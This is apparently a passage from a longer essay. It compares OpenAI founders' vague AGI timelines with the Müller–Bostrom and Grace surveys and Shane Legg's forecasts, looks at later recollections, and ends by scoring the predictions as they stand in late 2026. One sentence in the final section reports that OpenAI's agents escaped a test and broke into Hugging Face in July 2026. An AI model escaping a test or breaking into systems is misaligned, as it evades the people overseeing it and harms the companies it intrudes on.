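Researchers were already asking for much more exact forecasts. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 and published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked respondents when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents were to assume that science continued without a major disruption.

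Of the 549 people invited to respond, 170 did. Their median answers were 2022 for a 10 percent chance of AGI, 2040 for 50 percent and 2075 for 90 percent. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI or the theory of AI, and they may well expect AGI sooner than most. But the 29 replies from a list of a hundred leading AI authors had fairly similar medians of 2024, 2050 and 2070.

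Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They wrote to everyone who had published at two major conferences the year before, and 352 of 1,634 answered. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within nine years, by 2025, and a 50 percent chance within 45 years, by about 2061. Musk responded to this survey on Twitter.

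Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation. The date for a 50 percent chance was 122 years away, in 2138, which was 77 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. But a job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job, and much of the gap must come from the wording. Many of the researchers evidently gave numbers without having a settled view.

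Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind, put a 10 percent chance on human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050 in a question-and-answer post on LessWrong in 2011. He assumed that no global catastrophe would halt progress. At the end of that year he wrote on his blog that his forecast was a log-normal distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates) with its peak in 2025 and its average in 2028.

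Legg's estimates are precise enough to check for consistency. If his curve starts at the end of 2011, a peak in 2025 and an average in 2028 imply about a 10 percent chance by 2022 and a 90 percent chance by 2037. A few months earlier, he had given 2018 and 2050 for those probabilities, so Legg had become considerably more confident about the timing. Altman's "probably still decades away" is too vague to reveal such a change, because it fits both sets of dates.

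Comparing Altman's phrase with the surveys requires guessing what he meant. If "decades" means at least 20 years and "probably" means 70 percent, he gave SMI about a 30 percent chance of arriving by March 2035. A straight line between the survey's median dates gives about 27 percent by then for the leading authors and 39 percent for the whole sample. Since SMI is a harder target than doing most professions as well as a typical person, Altman may have expected slightly faster progress than the leading authors did. If "probably" means 90 percent, he would have expected slower progress than they did.

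A statement with a deadline could still be hard to test. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) set out to show that superhuman AI was "reasonably possible even within next 5 to 10 years". The ten years ended in May 2026, but superhuman AI could have been possible in that time without being built. The claim is therefore barely easier to refute than OpenAI's public statements about AGI, which gave no deadline.

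The founders knew that other people were putting numbers on their guesses. Bostrom printed the medians from his survey in *Superintelligence*, the book Altman recommended in his first essay. Legg's company was the rival Musk worried about most. OpenAI's leaders could have told readers how unsure they were by writing "10 percent by 2025, 50 percent by 2050" in any of their documents.

### Honest doubt or safe urgency

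The simplest explanation for the founders' vagueness is that they had no idea when AGI would come. A less flattering one is that vagueness was useful to them. "Sooner than is commonly believed" can persuade an engineer to change jobs or a legislator to hold a hearing, and it is hard to prove wrong because it gives no date.

Uncertainty is a better excuse for not naming a year than for not giving odds. Even a very uncertain person can give odds, such as a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2025 and only a 70 percent chance by 2100. But there was also an innocent reason to avoid numbers, because headlines leave out the odds. A founder who gave AGI a 10 percent chance by 2025 could expect to read that OpenAI had promised it by then. For example, after Altman wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, TechRadar ran the headline *Sam Altman predicts artificial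 superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* (2025).

If the founders were vague about dates because they were unsure, they should have been about as vague in private as in public, and they should have welcomed ways to reduce the uncertainty. Some of the evidence fits. Altman's 2015 emails to Musk contain no dates, and Sutskever wrote privately in February 2016 that the field lacked key ideas. Brockman asked the Senate to invest in "forecasting its progress, and predicting the onset of significant AI applications", and in 2018 he asked the House for better measurement. He would have had little reason to make these requests if he was being vague to avoid being proved wrong.

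Brockman also made AGI sound less urgent at times. When a House member asked him about jobs, he said people "always overestimate" how rapidly new technologies can change things in the short term. In his written testimony he recommended "neither panic nor a lack of caution".

If the founders were using vagueness to create urgency, we would expect them to have been more specific in private and to have leaned toward an early arrival when they hedged in public. Some of the evidence also fits this explanation. Sutskever's 2017 email was far more specific than the Charter, and his keynote made AGI sound closer than his podcast interview did.

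Brockman also told the House that arguments about AGI had relied too much on emotion and intuition, and that projecting progress needed "science-based reasoning". According to the transcript, he then said that OpenAI looked at the trends and worked out "what's going to be possible when", which suggests he was not simply in doubt about timing. But he gave the members a timeline only for more computing power. Either OpenAI had estimates he didn't share, or he was exaggerating what it could work out from the trends.

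Honest doubt better explains why the founders were vague about dates in 2015 and 2016. They were vague in most of their private messages too, and "decades away" was a poor way to frighten anyone into action. The other explanation, that they were vague in order to alarm people, is stronger for 2018, though it doesn't require anyone to have lied. Sutskever may have sincerely believed in a 10 percent chance and chosen a phrase that made it sound higher.

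Dated internal forecasts would help settle whether "a serious possibility" was a fair summary of Sutskever's view. If he had written in November 2018 that AGI had a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2025, it would have been. A forecast of 1 percent would make the phrase salesmanship, and one of 60 percent would mean he had played down the chance.

### What people remembered later

Later accounts often make the founders sound more certain than they were. Ross Andersen wrote in The Atlantic's *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?* (2023) that they started OpenAI because they believed AGI was "at last within reach". He described AGI as about as capable as a typical college graduate.

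OpenAI's founding announcement used almost the same words as Andersen, but it said that it was hard to predict when human-level AI "might come within reach", which implies that it had not yet done so. Altman had put SMI decades away that March, and Sutskever thought key ideas were missing two months after the launch. Andersen's sentence is fair if he meant only that the founders thought AGI had become worth attempting, since Altman's June 2015 email does propose to build "the first general AI". But nothing they wrote that year supports it as a statement about timing.

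In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from 2025, Altman said the early laboratory had "no idea, no even sketch of an idea" and compared it to an academic laboratory lost in the wilderness. His account supports the view that the early uncertainty was honest, but it slightly exaggerates, because by June 2016 OpenAI had published a plan with three projects and a way to score progress. Altman was also explaining why OpenAI had begun as a nonprofit, a choice he said he would not repeat and one that looks more forgivable if he knew little in 2015.

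In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman asked readers to think how "something close to AGI by 2025" would have sounded in 2020, presumably meaning that it would have sounded absurd. It should not have seemed so at OpenAI, where Sutskever had named 2023 to 2025 as the earliest window for AGI and had later told a conference to take near-term AGI seriously.

Brockman told Stratechery in September 2026 that OpenAI had at first imagined a "point in time that everyone agrees that is the AGI", and that things had not "played out like that at all" (*An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*). His recollection fits the announcement, which looked ahead to the time when human-level AI would come within reach as though everyone would notice.

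But the founders had given up the idea of AGI arriving all at once well before 2026. In December 2017 Altman wrote that people had stopped saying "singularity" partly because it implied a single moment, while the change now looked gradual. Six months later Brockman called the post-AGI world "more of an arbitrary marker" than a destination, and he told the House that people did not entirely agree on how to define AGI. If AGI is an arbitrary marker, a date for it means little until somebody defines the marker. Brockman could have given this as a better reason than the fog for not naming a year.

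Altman now names years more freely, but he still describes the event vaguely. In September 2025 Fortune reported in a headline that he thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. He had actually said he would be "very surprised" if there were no extraordinarily capable models by then that "do things that we ourselves cannot do". Since the 1990s, chess programs have done things that people cannot do, so the meaning of his prediction depends almost entirely on what he would count as "extraordinarily capable".

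### How the statements stand in late 2026

By October 2026 the time limits in five of the fifteen statements had passed. Brockman's compute forecast was badly wrong. Karpathy's reassurance held up, at least about threats to humanity as a whole, and Musk's two early warnings were too vague to judge. OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, but by then Musk's ten years had been over for 20 months and Karpathy's for seven. Sutskever's window of 2023 to 2025 also closed without AGI that most people would recognise, but he had given only the earliest dates, and hardware had not improved as fast as he assumed. Whether Altman's "decades" and Musk's "2030 to 2040" were right depends on whether AGI is already here, and even OpenAI's leaders describe this differently. According to Lockwood, Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI would achieve AGI by the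 end of the year, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, put the company 80 percent of the way there. A month later Brockman told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now", and that the model to cross most people's threshold might be the previous one, the new GPT-6 Astra or the next. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reported that Gary Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. Forecasters outside the company mostly expect a longer wait. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus had October 2032 for the first general AI system, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 among experts, if AGI comes this century, under a demanding definition. If Brockman is right, Musk's dates were too late, and Altman's "decades" will prove too cautious unless SMI takes much longer than AGI. If the experts are right,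 Altman was correct and Musk expected AGI at least ten years too soon.
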